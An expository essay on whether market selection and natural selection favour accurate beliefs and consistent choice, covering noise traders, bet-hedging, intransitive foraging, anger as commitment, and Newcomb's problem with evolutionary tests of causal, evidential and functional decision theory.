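Keeping mistaken people in the market may be a good thing. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that complete markets let people ruin themselves by betting on false beliefs. In its example, two people have logarithmic utility, and one believes the first of two outcomes has a 60% chance while the other believes it has a 40% chance. They trade until each has 0.6 units to consume in the outcome they think likelier and 0.4 in the other. If the true chance is between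 about 45% and 55%, both would have been better off with half a unit in each. Restricting bets can protect such people, but it also weakens the process that moves wealth to accurate traders.

### Noise traders

Noise traders act on signals that carry no information. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in papers from 1990 and 1991 that such traders might survive. According to Blume and Easley, the 1990 paper shows that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than informed traders because they take more risk. But its model fixes the number of noise traders in advance, so it can't show whether they would survive.

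In the second paper, noise traders underestimate the risks of particular assets and hold too much of them. Any one noise trader probably does badly, but De Long and his colleagues claimed that a few do so well that the group's share of wealth rises. Blume and Easley reply that this result requires infinitely many traders. In any finite group, every noise trader's share eventually falls towards zero, so the group's share does too.

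Kelly's race shows why the size of the group matters. Bettors who stake half their wealth each time have a high average after 100 bets, but that average depends heavily on people who win about 82 times or more. Only about one bettor in 500,000 is that lucky. A group of several million would probably include a few of them, and its total wealth might be high. After 1,000 bets, the average depends on people who win about 818 times, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so no real group would include anyone that lucky.

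Blume and Easley's reply seems right for a fixed set of traders, but their theorem leaves out the new traders who enter real markets. If inexperienced people bring in new money as fast as earlier ones lose theirs, noise traders could hold a steady share of wealth even though each of them does badly. Whether they do depends on how quickly losing traders quit and how many newcomers replace them.

A shock that hits many people at once can also favour mistaken traders. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), rational investors who want to maximise their own chance of survival all choose the same diversified portfolio, so a deep enough crash ruins them all. Irrational investors are scattered across other portfolios, so each is less likely to survive, but some of them will survive any crash. Unlike the cousins who shared their winnings from separate races, the rational investors all take the same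 risk, even though each chooses sensibly.

Mistaken traders might also persist because other traders make their mistakes less costly. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, applies the replicator equation to disciplined and careless traders. Disciplined traders profit from the careless ones' errors but also make it easier and cheaper for them to trade. Each type does better when the other is common, so the two can coexist. In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined trading costs more and the market settles at 37.5% disciplined traders. Removing the extra cost raises this to 62.5%, so careless traders still remain. But Zhang assumes these gains rather than deriving them from prices. Blume and Easley (2008) criticized papers that apply the replicator equation to markets without justifying it, and their criticism applies here.

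### Lucky survivors and accurate prices

Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, keeps the market complete and total consumption limited, but allows infinitely many beliefs. His main example uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each period, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, and traders bet on the next draw. Skilled traders can see into the urn, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader sticks to a fixed guess about the chance of red, and together these guesses cover every number between zero and one.

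The skilled traders vanish as a group if everyone is equally patient and only mildly averse to risk. The share of red balls eventually settles near some number, which is equally likely to be anything between zero and one. Nobody can know this number in advance, but some unskilled traders guess it by luck, and they end up with the wealth. As a group, the unskilled traders have beliefs as good as the skilled traders'. But each unskilled trader also expects an unusually high return from betting on their own guess, and with mild risk aversion this leads them to save more. Their advantage builds slowly. With a risk-aversion coefficient of one half, the ratio of unskilled to skilled traders' consumption grows roughly with the square root of time, so it takes a hundred times as long to become ten times as large.

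Prices still become accurate in Massari's model because the lucky survivors' guesses match the share of red balls. These survivors resemble Alchian's travellers who happened to choose the road with petrol. Someone who looked only at prices might think the market had rewarded skill.

Prices can also stay wrong after mistaken traders have lost almost everything. Massari cites earlier models in which traders who were overconfident about extremely unlikely events vanish but affect prices forever. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) finds something similar for bonds that pay out in the distant future. If a trader never revises her beliefs, her total disagreement with the market can drive her share of consumption to zero, but her influence on these bonds depends on whether her optimistic and pessimistic errors cancel out.

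## Where selection favours breaking the rules of rational choice

Blume and Easley's theorems leave open whether selection favours consistency itself. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) lists starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and even amoebas among the species that break economists' rules, which may be surprising because selection and rational choice both seem to maximise something. Some of these organisms may be making mistakes that selection hasn't removed. But in some settings selection seems to favour breaking the rules, so that an agent that kept to them would leave fewer descendants.

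### Errors that differ in cost

Stich's rats could benefit from a cautious rule because its errors were cheap. Avoiding errors can also cost more than it saves.

Suppose a rabbit often hears rustling in the grass, and a weasel causes 5% of the rustles. Running away costs 1 unit of energy, while staying put when there is a weasel costs the equivalent of 200 units. The rabbit does better by running whenever

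chance of a weasel × 200 > 1

so it should run if the chance is above 1 in 200. A rabbit that runs from every rustle is wrong 95% of the time and pays 1 unit per rustle. A rabbit that ignores every rustle is right 95% of the time and pays 10 units on average. A third rabbit always looks first, which costs it 2 units, and runs only from real weasels. It never makes a mistake but pays 2.05 units per rustle, about twice as much as the rabbit that always runs.

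Error management theory generalises the point. In the independent researcher Nathan Fox's account of it, biases evolved to minimise the harm from false alarms and missed dangers. This needn't involve irrational choice, because a rabbit that knows the true odds and how bad each outcome would be also runs from every rustle. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. For example, a rabbit that thinks a weasel is twice as likely as it really is, but half as harmful, has two false beliefs yet runs at exactly the right times.

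Stich's second objection applies even if selection favours rules that usually produce true beliefs. One kind of toad learns from a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but it will keep swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full. Its rule for what is good to eat presumably works well where toads live, but Stich doubts that this makes the rule appropriate for pellets. He also rejects defining rational inference as whatever inference selection favours. Psychologists who report irrationality mean that people break the rules of logic and probability, so showing that the habit evolved doesn't refute their claim.

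### Risks that everyone shares

A drought can hit every household in a valley at once, unlike a weasel, which catches one rabbit at a time. Stanford University's *Stanford scholar suggests how evolution wired us for "irrational" decisions* describes a proposal by James Holland Jones and Michael Price about such shared dangers. A single generation without offspring ends a lineage, however well the others did, so a herding household may do well to keep some drought-tolerant camels alongside its more productive goats. Jones and Price expect selection to make people overestimate how likely rare disasters are. But the bettor who stakes a fifth of her wealth in Kelly's race avoids ruin while judging the odds accurately, so the danger of extinction explains caution better than it explains false beliefs.

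Shared risk can also make it pay to choose at random. Suppose a safe option always yields 1.5 offspring, while a risky one yields 3 in good years and 0.5 in bad years. Good and bad years are equally likely, and everyone has the same kind of year. If a fraction q of a type's members take the risk, the type multiplies by 1.5 + 1.5q in a good year and by 1.5 − q in a bad one. Over one year of each kind it multiplies by

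(1.5 + 1.5q) × (1.5 − q)

which is largest when q is one quarter.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Average | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always risky | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Risky a quarter of the time | 1.875 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.53 |

Always taking the risk gives the highest average but the slowest long-run growth. The mixed type grows fastest in the long run, and after 100 generations with equal numbers of good and bad years it has grown about 7.7 times as much as the safe type. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called this mixing adaptive coin-flipping in 1982. No parent needs to plan the mixture, because each individual can decide at random, with a one in four chance of taking the risk. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) compares the mathematics to that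 of spreading money over several investments.

Expected utility theory gives no reason to toss the coin, because a lottery can never be better than both of its prizes. Someone who prefers the safe option to the risky one should also prefer it to a lottery between the two, since with the lottery she might get the risky one. If she prefers the risky option, she should take it. Yet here the type that tosses the coin outgrows the types that don't.

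The conflict is sharper when each option sometimes fails completely. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* models individuals that choose between two actions with an inherited probability. Suppose the individuals are birds that nest once. Valley nests all fail in wet years, hillside nests all fail in dry years, and 70% of years are dry. Each bird has the best chance of raising young if it nests in the valley. But a type whose members all nest in the valley dies out in the first wet year. The type that grows fastest sends 70% of its members to the valley and 30% to the hillside, where they have a lower chance of raising young but allow the type to survive wet years.

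Neither result would hold if each individual had its own good or bad year. The type that always takes the risk would then grow by a factor of 1.75 every generation and outgrow the rest. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) reviews the theory that Robson built on this contrast in 1996. If gambles are independent across individuals, selection favours people who maximise an appropriate form of expected utility. If everyone shares the outcome, selection may favour interdependent preferences, meaning that how much someone wants an outcome depends on what happens to other people, even though the gamble looks the same to the person taking it.

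The result depends on how births are spread over time. Robson and Robalino report a 2013 objection by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes, who let births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. In that case, a population that grows 3% a month half the time and 1% a month the other half grows 2% a month in the long run, whether or not its members have their good months together, so sharing a risk carries no penalty. Robson and Larry Samuelson replied in 2019 that the difference between shared and independent risks generally returns once fertility and mortality depend on age, as they do in people, although selection doesn't always favour the independent risk.

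In a laboratory experiment, Oprea and Robalino (2024) found that people treat the two kinds of risk differently even when they share the outcome only with the other participants. This fits the theory, but people might also have learned to dislike shared losses during their lives, for example because it is hard to get help when everyone has lost.

Shared risk may also have affected patience, which helped decide who survived in the market models. Robson and Robalino estimate that a population of hunter-gatherers with no deaths before the age of 45 would grow by about 5.5% a year. Human numbers barely grew over most of prehistory, so deaths must have cancelled this growth. Ordinary deaths of 2% a year would cancel only part of it, but a catastrophe that kills 97% of people, with a 1% chance each year, would cancel the rest. Such catastrophes add only about one percentage point to a person's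 yearly risk of death, so someone considering only her own risk would discount the future by about 3% a year. Selection would favour a rate of about 5.5%, because the catastrophe hits everyone at once. The frequency of the catastrophes is an assumption chosen to make the numbers balance.

### Choices that run in circles

Ana's circular preferences between three cities cost her money, but circular choices can sometimes be worth making. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can choose food A over B, B over C and C over A. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives two conditions for this result. The food available now must indicate what will be available soon, and at least one food must take more or less time to handle than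 the others.

In a simplified example, a bird can eat only one item at a time, so whenever it eats one, it gives up the food it could have gathered in that time. It gives up 1 calorie a minute in poor conditions and 3 in rich conditions.

| Item | Calories | Minutes to eat | Net gain in poor conditions | Net gain in rich conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| B | 14 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
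| C | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The bird should take the biggest item it can find when food is scarce and the quickest when food is plentiful. If A and C appear together only when food is plentiful, and the other two pairs appear when it is scarce, the bird should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A bird with a fixed ranking of the three items would get less food.

Ana's dealer could still make money from this bird by offering it pairs that no longer matched the conditions, because the bird's choices are safe only while the pairs it sees carry their usual information.

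The same reasoning can lead someone to break another rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a person who picks A from A, B and C to still pick A when C is gone. An example from the University of Bristol is a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. She may prefer house B if only A and B are for sale, but a third house can make A the better purchase, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

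Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found that an option can insure an animal against a run of bad luck even if the animal never takes it. A forager might take a rich but unreliable food when it knows that a dependable one is nearby, and refuse the same food when it has no such fallback.

### Anger as a commitment

Selection can also change what agents want while their choices stay perfectly consistent. Rolls holds that genes define goals and leave much of the behaviour to the animal. Robson and Robalino add that genes do this because local conditions change too quickly for selection to prescribe every action.

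An agent can gain from wanting something other than what helps it survive and reproduce, if this changes how others treat it. Suppose Ruth owns an orchard, and her neighbour can steal $4 worth of apples. Punishing him afterwards would cost her another $6 and cost him $10. If Ruth cares only about money, she lets the theft go, and a neighbour who knows this will steal. If she would gladly pay $6 for revenge and he knows it, he leaves her apples alone. She never has to pay for revenge, and she ends up $4 richer than if she cared only about money.

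Everything depends on whether the neighbour can tell. Suppose that he can't, and that a share v of owners are vengeful. A theft gains him $4 and costs him $10 if the owner turns out to be vengeful, so on average he gains

4 − 10v

and he steals if fewer than 40% of owners are vengeful. Calm owners then lose $4 per theft and vengeful ones lose $10, so the vengeful become rarer still. If more than 40% are vengeful, nobody steals, and the two types do equally well. But if thieves occasionally steal by mistake, vengeful owners lose more each time, and their share slowly falls until stealing pays again.

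Vengeful owners can do better than calm ones even if the neighbour doesn't always recognise them. Suppose vengeful owners are rare, and he recognises one with probability r but otherwise takes her for a calm owner and steals. She then loses $10 × (1 − r) on average, which is less than a calm owner's $4 if r is above 60%.

This suggests one reason people have emotions such as anger. A red face and a shaking voice are hard to produce at will, so they can show a neighbour that someone would take revenge even at a loss. If calm owners could easily fake these signs, they would be protected without taking revenge at a loss. Once fewer than 40% of angry faces were genuine, thieves would ignore them, and the genuinely angry would lose most.

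Past behaviour is another way to learn what someone wants. Robson and Robalino point out that people can infer others' preferences only from their actions. But an owner who cares only about money might also punish the first thief, if her neighbours were watching and spending the $6 gave her a reputation that prevented several later thefts. A record of punishment therefore doesn't prove that she is vengeful, and where reputations deter theft well, there may be little need for vengeful preferences.

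Visible preferences can support kinder commitments too, such as keeping a promise after the benefits of breaking it become clear, or cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with others of the same type. If preferences are invisible, they affect what an agent does but not how others treat it, so an agent who passes up a gain gets nothing in return. Selection then favours agents who act as if they wanted whatever makes their type grow.

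### Inferior strategies that survive

Ruth's anger at least does her some good. But even a dominated strategy, meaning one that always does worse than some other strategy, can survive under the Stanford Encyclopedia's learning rule, in which people switch to strategies that currently do better than their own.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a strategy can survive even when another always does better. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a tie scores 0. The population never settles down under this rule. When many people play paper, scissors does best and becomes common, which makes rock the best choice, and then paper again. Now add a fourth strategy, blunt scissors, which always scores 0.1 less than scissors. While paper is common, blunt scissors scores much more than paper, so some paper players switch to it. They gradually move on to ordinary scissors, which scores slightly better,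 but before they have all switched, paper becomes common again and more paper players take up blunt scissors.

Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads in proportion to how common it already is, so blunt scissors would die out. The ratio of blunt to ordinary scissors players would shrink by about 10% per unit of time, whatever the other players did. If the two started equally common, there would be fewer than one blunt player for every hundred ordinary ones after 50 units.

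Blunt scissors can survive selection here without being favoured by it, but only if its handicap is small and the cycle continues. If the population stopped cycling, people would have time to find the better version.

### When the options are fully described

Many violations disappear once each option's description includes everything that matters to the agent. The economist Herbert Gintis made this reply to McNamara and colleagues in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). In his view there are more than three options, because a food that will soon vanish is a different option from the same food when it will stay. The bird in the example consistently aims to gather as many calories as it can. Its choices look circular only to someone who labels the options A, B and C and leaves out the conditions.

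An experiment on starlings supports the reply. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik let the birds choose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. They also trained the birds with a third option, a decoy that was worse than both. Changing the decoy seemed to shift the birds' preference between the other two, which would break the independence rule. But one decoy provided more food than the other, so the birds also differed in how hungry they were. When the researchers evened this out with extra food, they no longer found a difference. Varying the birds' food without any decoy also changed their preferences. Each group had only six birds, and the original decoy effect was borderline, so the experiment is stronger evidence that hunger can produce such a pattern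 than that decoys never do.

The reply needs limits, because without them no behaviour could show that someone is inconsistent. Ana could insist that "Chicago instead of Memphis" and "Chicago instead of New York" are two different goods, and then none of her choices would count as circular. The starling experiment avoids this problem because the researchers could change the birds' hunger separately and see whether their choices changed with it.

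Coin-flipping can also be made consistent by changing the individual's goal. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* distinguishes what a population maximises, such as long-run growth, from the idea that each individual behaves like a maximising agent. Suppose each individual wants the largest expected share of the next generation, and a quarter of the population takes the risk. The population multiplies by 1.875 in good years and by 1.25 in bad ones. Relative to this growth, a safe individual leaves 1.5/1.875 = 0.8 offspring in a good year and 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 in a bad one, while a risky individual leaves 3/1.875 = 1.6 and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Both average 1, so each individual is indifferent between the options and loses nothing by tossing a coin.

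The individual's choices are now consistent, but how much it values its offspring depends on how many everyone else has. Someone who only wanted as many children as possible would always take the risk, and her type would decline. Ruth's revenge is also consistent with her preferences, but only because she wants something besides money. In both cases selection can leave the economists' rules intact and change the agent's values instead.

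Other violations are real mistakes. Blunt scissors does worse than scissors however one describes the game, unless people enjoy playing blunt scissors. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) found that starlings preferred an option with a lower chance of food if it told them straight away whether food was coming. Information that came just before the outcome did not have this effect. The birds couldn't use the early information, so they got less food by preferring it. In the wild, the same preference would be useful, because a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase. Selection seems to have favoured a good rule, and the birds lose food by using it where it doesn't work, as with Stich's toad.

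An animal may also break the rules because of how its nervous system is built. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes worms that preferred one chemical to another by about two to one. Adding a third chemical reversed the preference, although only about 10% of the worms went to the new one. The paper traces the irrational behaviour to effects within single sensory neurons. A change in food intake is a less obvious explanation here than it was for the starlings, but the reversal alone doesn't show that breaking the rules helps the worms reproduce.

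Much of the animal evidence has that gap. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* argues that natural selection doesn't require coherent choices, but leaves to future studies the question of how much such biases affect fitness. Other results suggest that animals choose more consistently when more is at stake. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, one well-fed monkey made circular choices between foods, and hunger made the monkeys' choices more consistent. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered male flies females from several genetic lines. The males' choices followed a consistent ranking, and choosing this way helped them have more offspring.

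## Which decision theory selection favours

The rules of consistent choice require an agent to pick the option with the best expected results, but they don't specify how to work out what would happen if she picked something else. This becomes a problem when other people can predict her choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already studied her, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take just that box. Whatever the opaque box contains, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Yet people who take only the opaque box ("one-boxers") nearly always get $1,000,000, while people who take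 both ("two-boxers") nearly always get $1,000.

If money decides whose habits spread, one-boxing will spread. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that makes it rational.

### Three decision theories

A decision theory is a general account of how an agent should choose. In three of these theories, the agent should maximise expected utility, but the theories differ in which probabilities she should use.

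Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence and weights each outcome by its probability given that choice. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 for taking both, so the theory recommends taking one.

Causal decision theory counts only what a choice would cause, not what it is merely evidence for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the theory recommends taking both boxes.

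The evidential theory seems to do well in Newcomb's problem but badly in a case about smoking. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, imagines that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. The gene is present in 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and it raises the risk of cancer from 20% to 80%. A smoker then has a 65% chance of cancer and a non-smoker 26%. If cancer costs 100 units of utility and smoking adds 5, the expected utility under the evidential theory is −60 for smoking and −26 for not smoking. The theory therefore recommends not smoking, even though this doesn't lower anyone's risk of cancer. Its defenders reply that the urge to smoke is already evidence of the gene, and that acting on the urge adds no further evidence.

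Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is meant to get both cases right. *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives the rule for this family of theories, which is to decide "as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm". The agent asks what would change if her way of deciding gave a different answer, including what anyone who had worked out how she decides would predict. She takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on her way of deciding, and she smokes because her genes don't. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* had reached the same two answers with an earlier version of the theory. Topper admits that nobody has a method for finding such dependencies in data, so for now the theory works only in problems simple enough for people to map by hand.

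The theories also disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players think alike. Suppose two players can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and their similar thinking makes their choices match with probability q. A causal agent holds the other player's choice fixed and keeps her dollar. An evidential agent expects $(3q − 1) if she gives and $3(1 − q) if she doesn't, so she gives if q is above two thirds. A functional agent reasons in much the same way, provided the match comes from a shared way of deciding.

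### When like meets like

Selection can favour giving even if nobody does these calculations. Skyrms (1994) argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that when individuals don't meet at random, the right framework for evolution is the one that Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* and that became evidential decision theory.

Take a population of givers and keepers who play the same game, with payoffs in offspring. Each individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random, so r measures assortment, or how far like meets like. If a share x of the population are givers, a giver meets another giver with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a keeper meets one with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are

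giver: 3 × [r + (1 − r)x] − 1

keeper: 3 × (1 − r)x

The difference is 3r − 1 for any x. Givers therefore spread if r is above one third and decline if it is below.

With r at one half and givers at 10% of the population, a giver meets another giver 55% of the time and gains 0.65 on average, while a keeper meets a giver only 5% of the time and gains 0.15. A giver would gain 1 more by keeping her gift in any one meeting, because that wouldn't change what her partner does. An agent who reasons causally about her own payoff would therefore refuse to give at every level of assortment. Yet the givers take over, and everyone ends up with 2 instead of the 0 they would get if everyone kept.

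Family life is one source of assortment. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for giving to siblings would spread in this game, while a gene for giving to cousins, whose relatedness is one eighth, would not. If players meet at random, r is zero and selection favours the keepers.

The condition 3r > 1 also has a causal reading. The biologist W. D. Hamilton added up an act's effects on everyone's reproduction, weighting each by how closely related the person is to the actor. Giving lowers the actor's reproduction by 1 and raises a relative's by 3, so its total weighted effect is −1 + 3r. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that this approach, called inclusive fitness, resembles causal decision theory in structure. Inclusive fitness is mathematically equivalent to counting each individual's own offspring, but the paper argues that only Hamilton's version clearly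 separates the causes involved.

A woman who cares only about her own children, but treats her choice as evidence about what her sister will choose, will therefore give when r is above one third. A woman who reasons causally and cares about her sister's children r times as much as her own will also give when r is above one third. Selection for giving could produce either woman, so it could change an agent's decision theory or her values.

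### Letting the theories compete

In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) modelled selection on how players reason. They randomly matched players with predictors who could see what type of player they faced. One type took its own predictability into account when calculating expected utility and chose one box, while the other ignored it and chose both. Selection favoured the one-boxers. They showed that this requires no unusual kind of causation, because a player's type exists before the prediction and can influence both the prediction and the choice. With Newcomb's usual prizes, one-boxers earn more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

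Topper ran computer simulations in which functional agents compete with causal ones. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and leaves the cooperator with 1. The population of 10,000 contains functional agents, unconditional cooperators, and defectors, who stand in for causal agents. Before each game, both players receive a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. Functional agents assume that others like them who receive the same signal will make the same choice, so they cooperate when the signal is "functional" and defect otherwise.

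If all three types are equally common, their average payoffs are:

| Type | Against defectors | Against cooperators | Against functional agents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

Functional agents do slightly worse than defectors against everyone except one another. After every 100 games, 1% of the population reproduces, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, and 1% dies, with low scorers more likely to be chosen. Another 0.1% switch to a random type. Functional agents come to dominate if the signal is right about 65% of the time or more. At 60% or below, they defect against everyone, so they do no better than causal agents.

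Topper's results cast doubt on his conclusion that causal agents are vulnerable to invasion and functional agents are not. When causal agents started with a large majority, functional agents took over only if types sometimes changed at random. Without these mutations, causal agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. When functional agents are very rare, a signal that they have met one of their own is probably a mistake, so they have little reason to trust it. They then defect like everyone else, and selection favours neither type until chance has made functional agents more common.

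The simulation also leaves out mimics, which send the functional signal and then defect. A mimic that sent the signal 90% of the time would average 9.4 against functional agents, who average 6.7 against each other. Mimics would therefore spread until the signal was no longer worth trusting. The same would happen to an angry face if calm orchard owners could fake one.

The result also does not show that selection favours functional decision theory in particular. No evidential agents took part, and in this game they could cooperate for much the same reasons. An agent that cooperates out of fixed habit whenever the signal is "functional", without any reasoning, would also score 6.8 in the first round.

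Topper's version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes would be a better test. The predictor fills the large box only if he expects the player to leave the small one even when she can see that both are full. A functional agent leaves it, but an evidential agent would take both, because she can already see the money and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Topper again included only causal and functional agents. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time, functional agents took over quickly, and even a population that started out entirely causal reached about the same state within 200 generations. When he drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, functional agents took over in three runs out of six. If the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too similar, functional agents also take both boxes, and the two types do equally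 well.

In Topper's last game, everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Functional agents settled at about 78% of the population and causal agents at 22%. But he had programmed the causal agents to ignore one another when they estimated the average, a choice he admits is "perhaps rather shallow". A causal agent can expect others like her to guess what she guesses, even though she denies that her guess affects theirs.

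All of this requires agents who can tell what others intend. Topper gives the example of poker, where players look for signs of one another's intentions. He thinks AI systems would meet this condition more fully, since they might inspect each other's code or play against exact copies of themselves.

### Why two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers sometimes ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) answered that the riches were "reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose.

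Some situations reward bad reasoning. Suppose a king who can read minds gives land to everyone who sincerely believes that seven and five make thirteen. Families who believe it will grow rich and have more children, even though their arithmetic is wrong.

One-boxers can reply that Newcomb's predictor, unlike this king, responds only to which boxes players will take, not to how they think, and that everyone knows in advance which choice tends to come with a million. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of this argument, which is that one-boxing has a foreseeably better return. *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed's claim that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

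Two-boxers think this compares people who had different opportunities. Among players whose opaque box is full, those who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000 and those who take one leave with $1,000,000. Among players whose opaque box is empty, the amounts are $1,000 and nothing. A friend who could see inside the box would always advise taking both. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a fictional two-boxer concludes that rationality shows in how much wealth people create over the long run, not in how much they have. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to what the player would otherwise get.

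*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that the defence from unequal opportunities is unavailable to people who accept the usual view of Frankfurt cases, in which someone stands ready to stop a person from choosing otherwise but never has to step in. *Richness and rationality* agrees with Lewis on the narrower point that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is right.

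The smoking case is a problem for one-boxers who simply compare averages, because functional decision theory tells people to smoke even though non-smokers in that case are much healthier than smokers. To explain why averages matter in one case and not in the other, the theory's defenders can imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people decision theories. People assigned to smoke would get cancer no more often than the rest, whereas those assigned to take one box, before the predictor studied them, would become rich.

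Selection resembles this experiment only if decision theories are inherited independently of everything else that affects success. If a taste for smoking always came with the cancer gene, families of smokers would die out even though smoking did them no harm.

A fair experiment shows which way of deciding is more advantageous to have. Lewis could accept that result and still call one-boxing irrational. Suppose a causal agent hears about the game on Monday, and the predictor will study her on Tuesday. On Monday she would choose to become a one-boxer, since this would cause him to fill the box. If she first hears about the game on Wednesday, she sees no reason to change, because changing can no longer affect what is in the box. Lewis and defenders of one-boxing disagree about what she should do on Wednesday, and the number of descendants each type leaves can't settle that.

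### The hitchhiker who pays

In a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert without money. A driver offers to take him to town if he promises to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Nothing will force him to pay, but the driver is good at spotting lies and will leave him behind if she thinks he is lying. A causal agent would keep the money once he is safe, because paying would then bring him nothing. An evidential agent would keep it too, because he already knows that she rescued him. A functional agent would pay, because the driver's judgement in the desert depended on what he would decide in town.

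Topper supposes that the driver judges correctly 70% of the time and that being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A man who would pay then loses $300,700 on average, compared with $700,000 for a man who wouldn't. If everyone made one such trip per generation and those left behind died childless, 70% of payers would survive but only 30% of non-payers. Starting from equal numbers, payers would outnumber non-payers by about 69 to one after five generations.

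*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this kind of selection gave people their sense of right and wrong. In its analogy, natural selection is the driver, and only minds that would "pay" get through to the next generation. The post applies this even to parents, who might care only about themselves but have a decision theory that makes them look after their children. It acknowledges that behaviour alone can't distinguish this from ordinary love, but prefers the decision-theory explanation because it assumes less about what people value.

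A commenter on the post objected that people are bad at lying and dislike breaking promises, and that these traits are enough. Suppose Lena reasons causally but would rather lose $1,500 than break her word. This helps her in the same way that Ruth's anger helps Ruth. The driver can see that Lena means her promise, and she keeps it in town. Selection acts on what people do and on the signs they give beforehand, so it would favour her as much as a functional reasoner. Explaining her behaviour by her dislike of breaking promises also fits better with Rolls's view that genes work by defining goals.

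Other cases could distinguish Lena from a functional agent. If the driver asked for $2,000, Lena would break her promise, while a functional agent would pay anything up to about $571,000. If the driver tossed a coin to decide whether to believe the promise, Lena would still pay the $1,000, but a functional agent would keep the money. Selection could favour one type over the other only if such cases were common.

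Lena isn't the only substitute for a functional reasoner. The hitchhiker might pay because the driver is his sister, or because everyone in town would hear that he had cheated the driver.

### Do people reason this way?

Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating because people who think alike will reach the same conclusion. In principle, it can evolve. If a planet kept producing near-copies of its inhabitants in proportion to how well they did in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents who cooperated with their near-copies and defected against everyone else would multiply faster than agents who always defected. Earth is a little like this, since birth and upbringing make children resemble their parents and neighbours.

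People don't seem to reason this way much. In 1983 Hofstadter asked twenty friends to play a game of this kind for his column in *Scientific American*. Fourteen defected, and some of the six who cooperated had other reasons. One didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Dennett would rather be cheated than cheat someone else.

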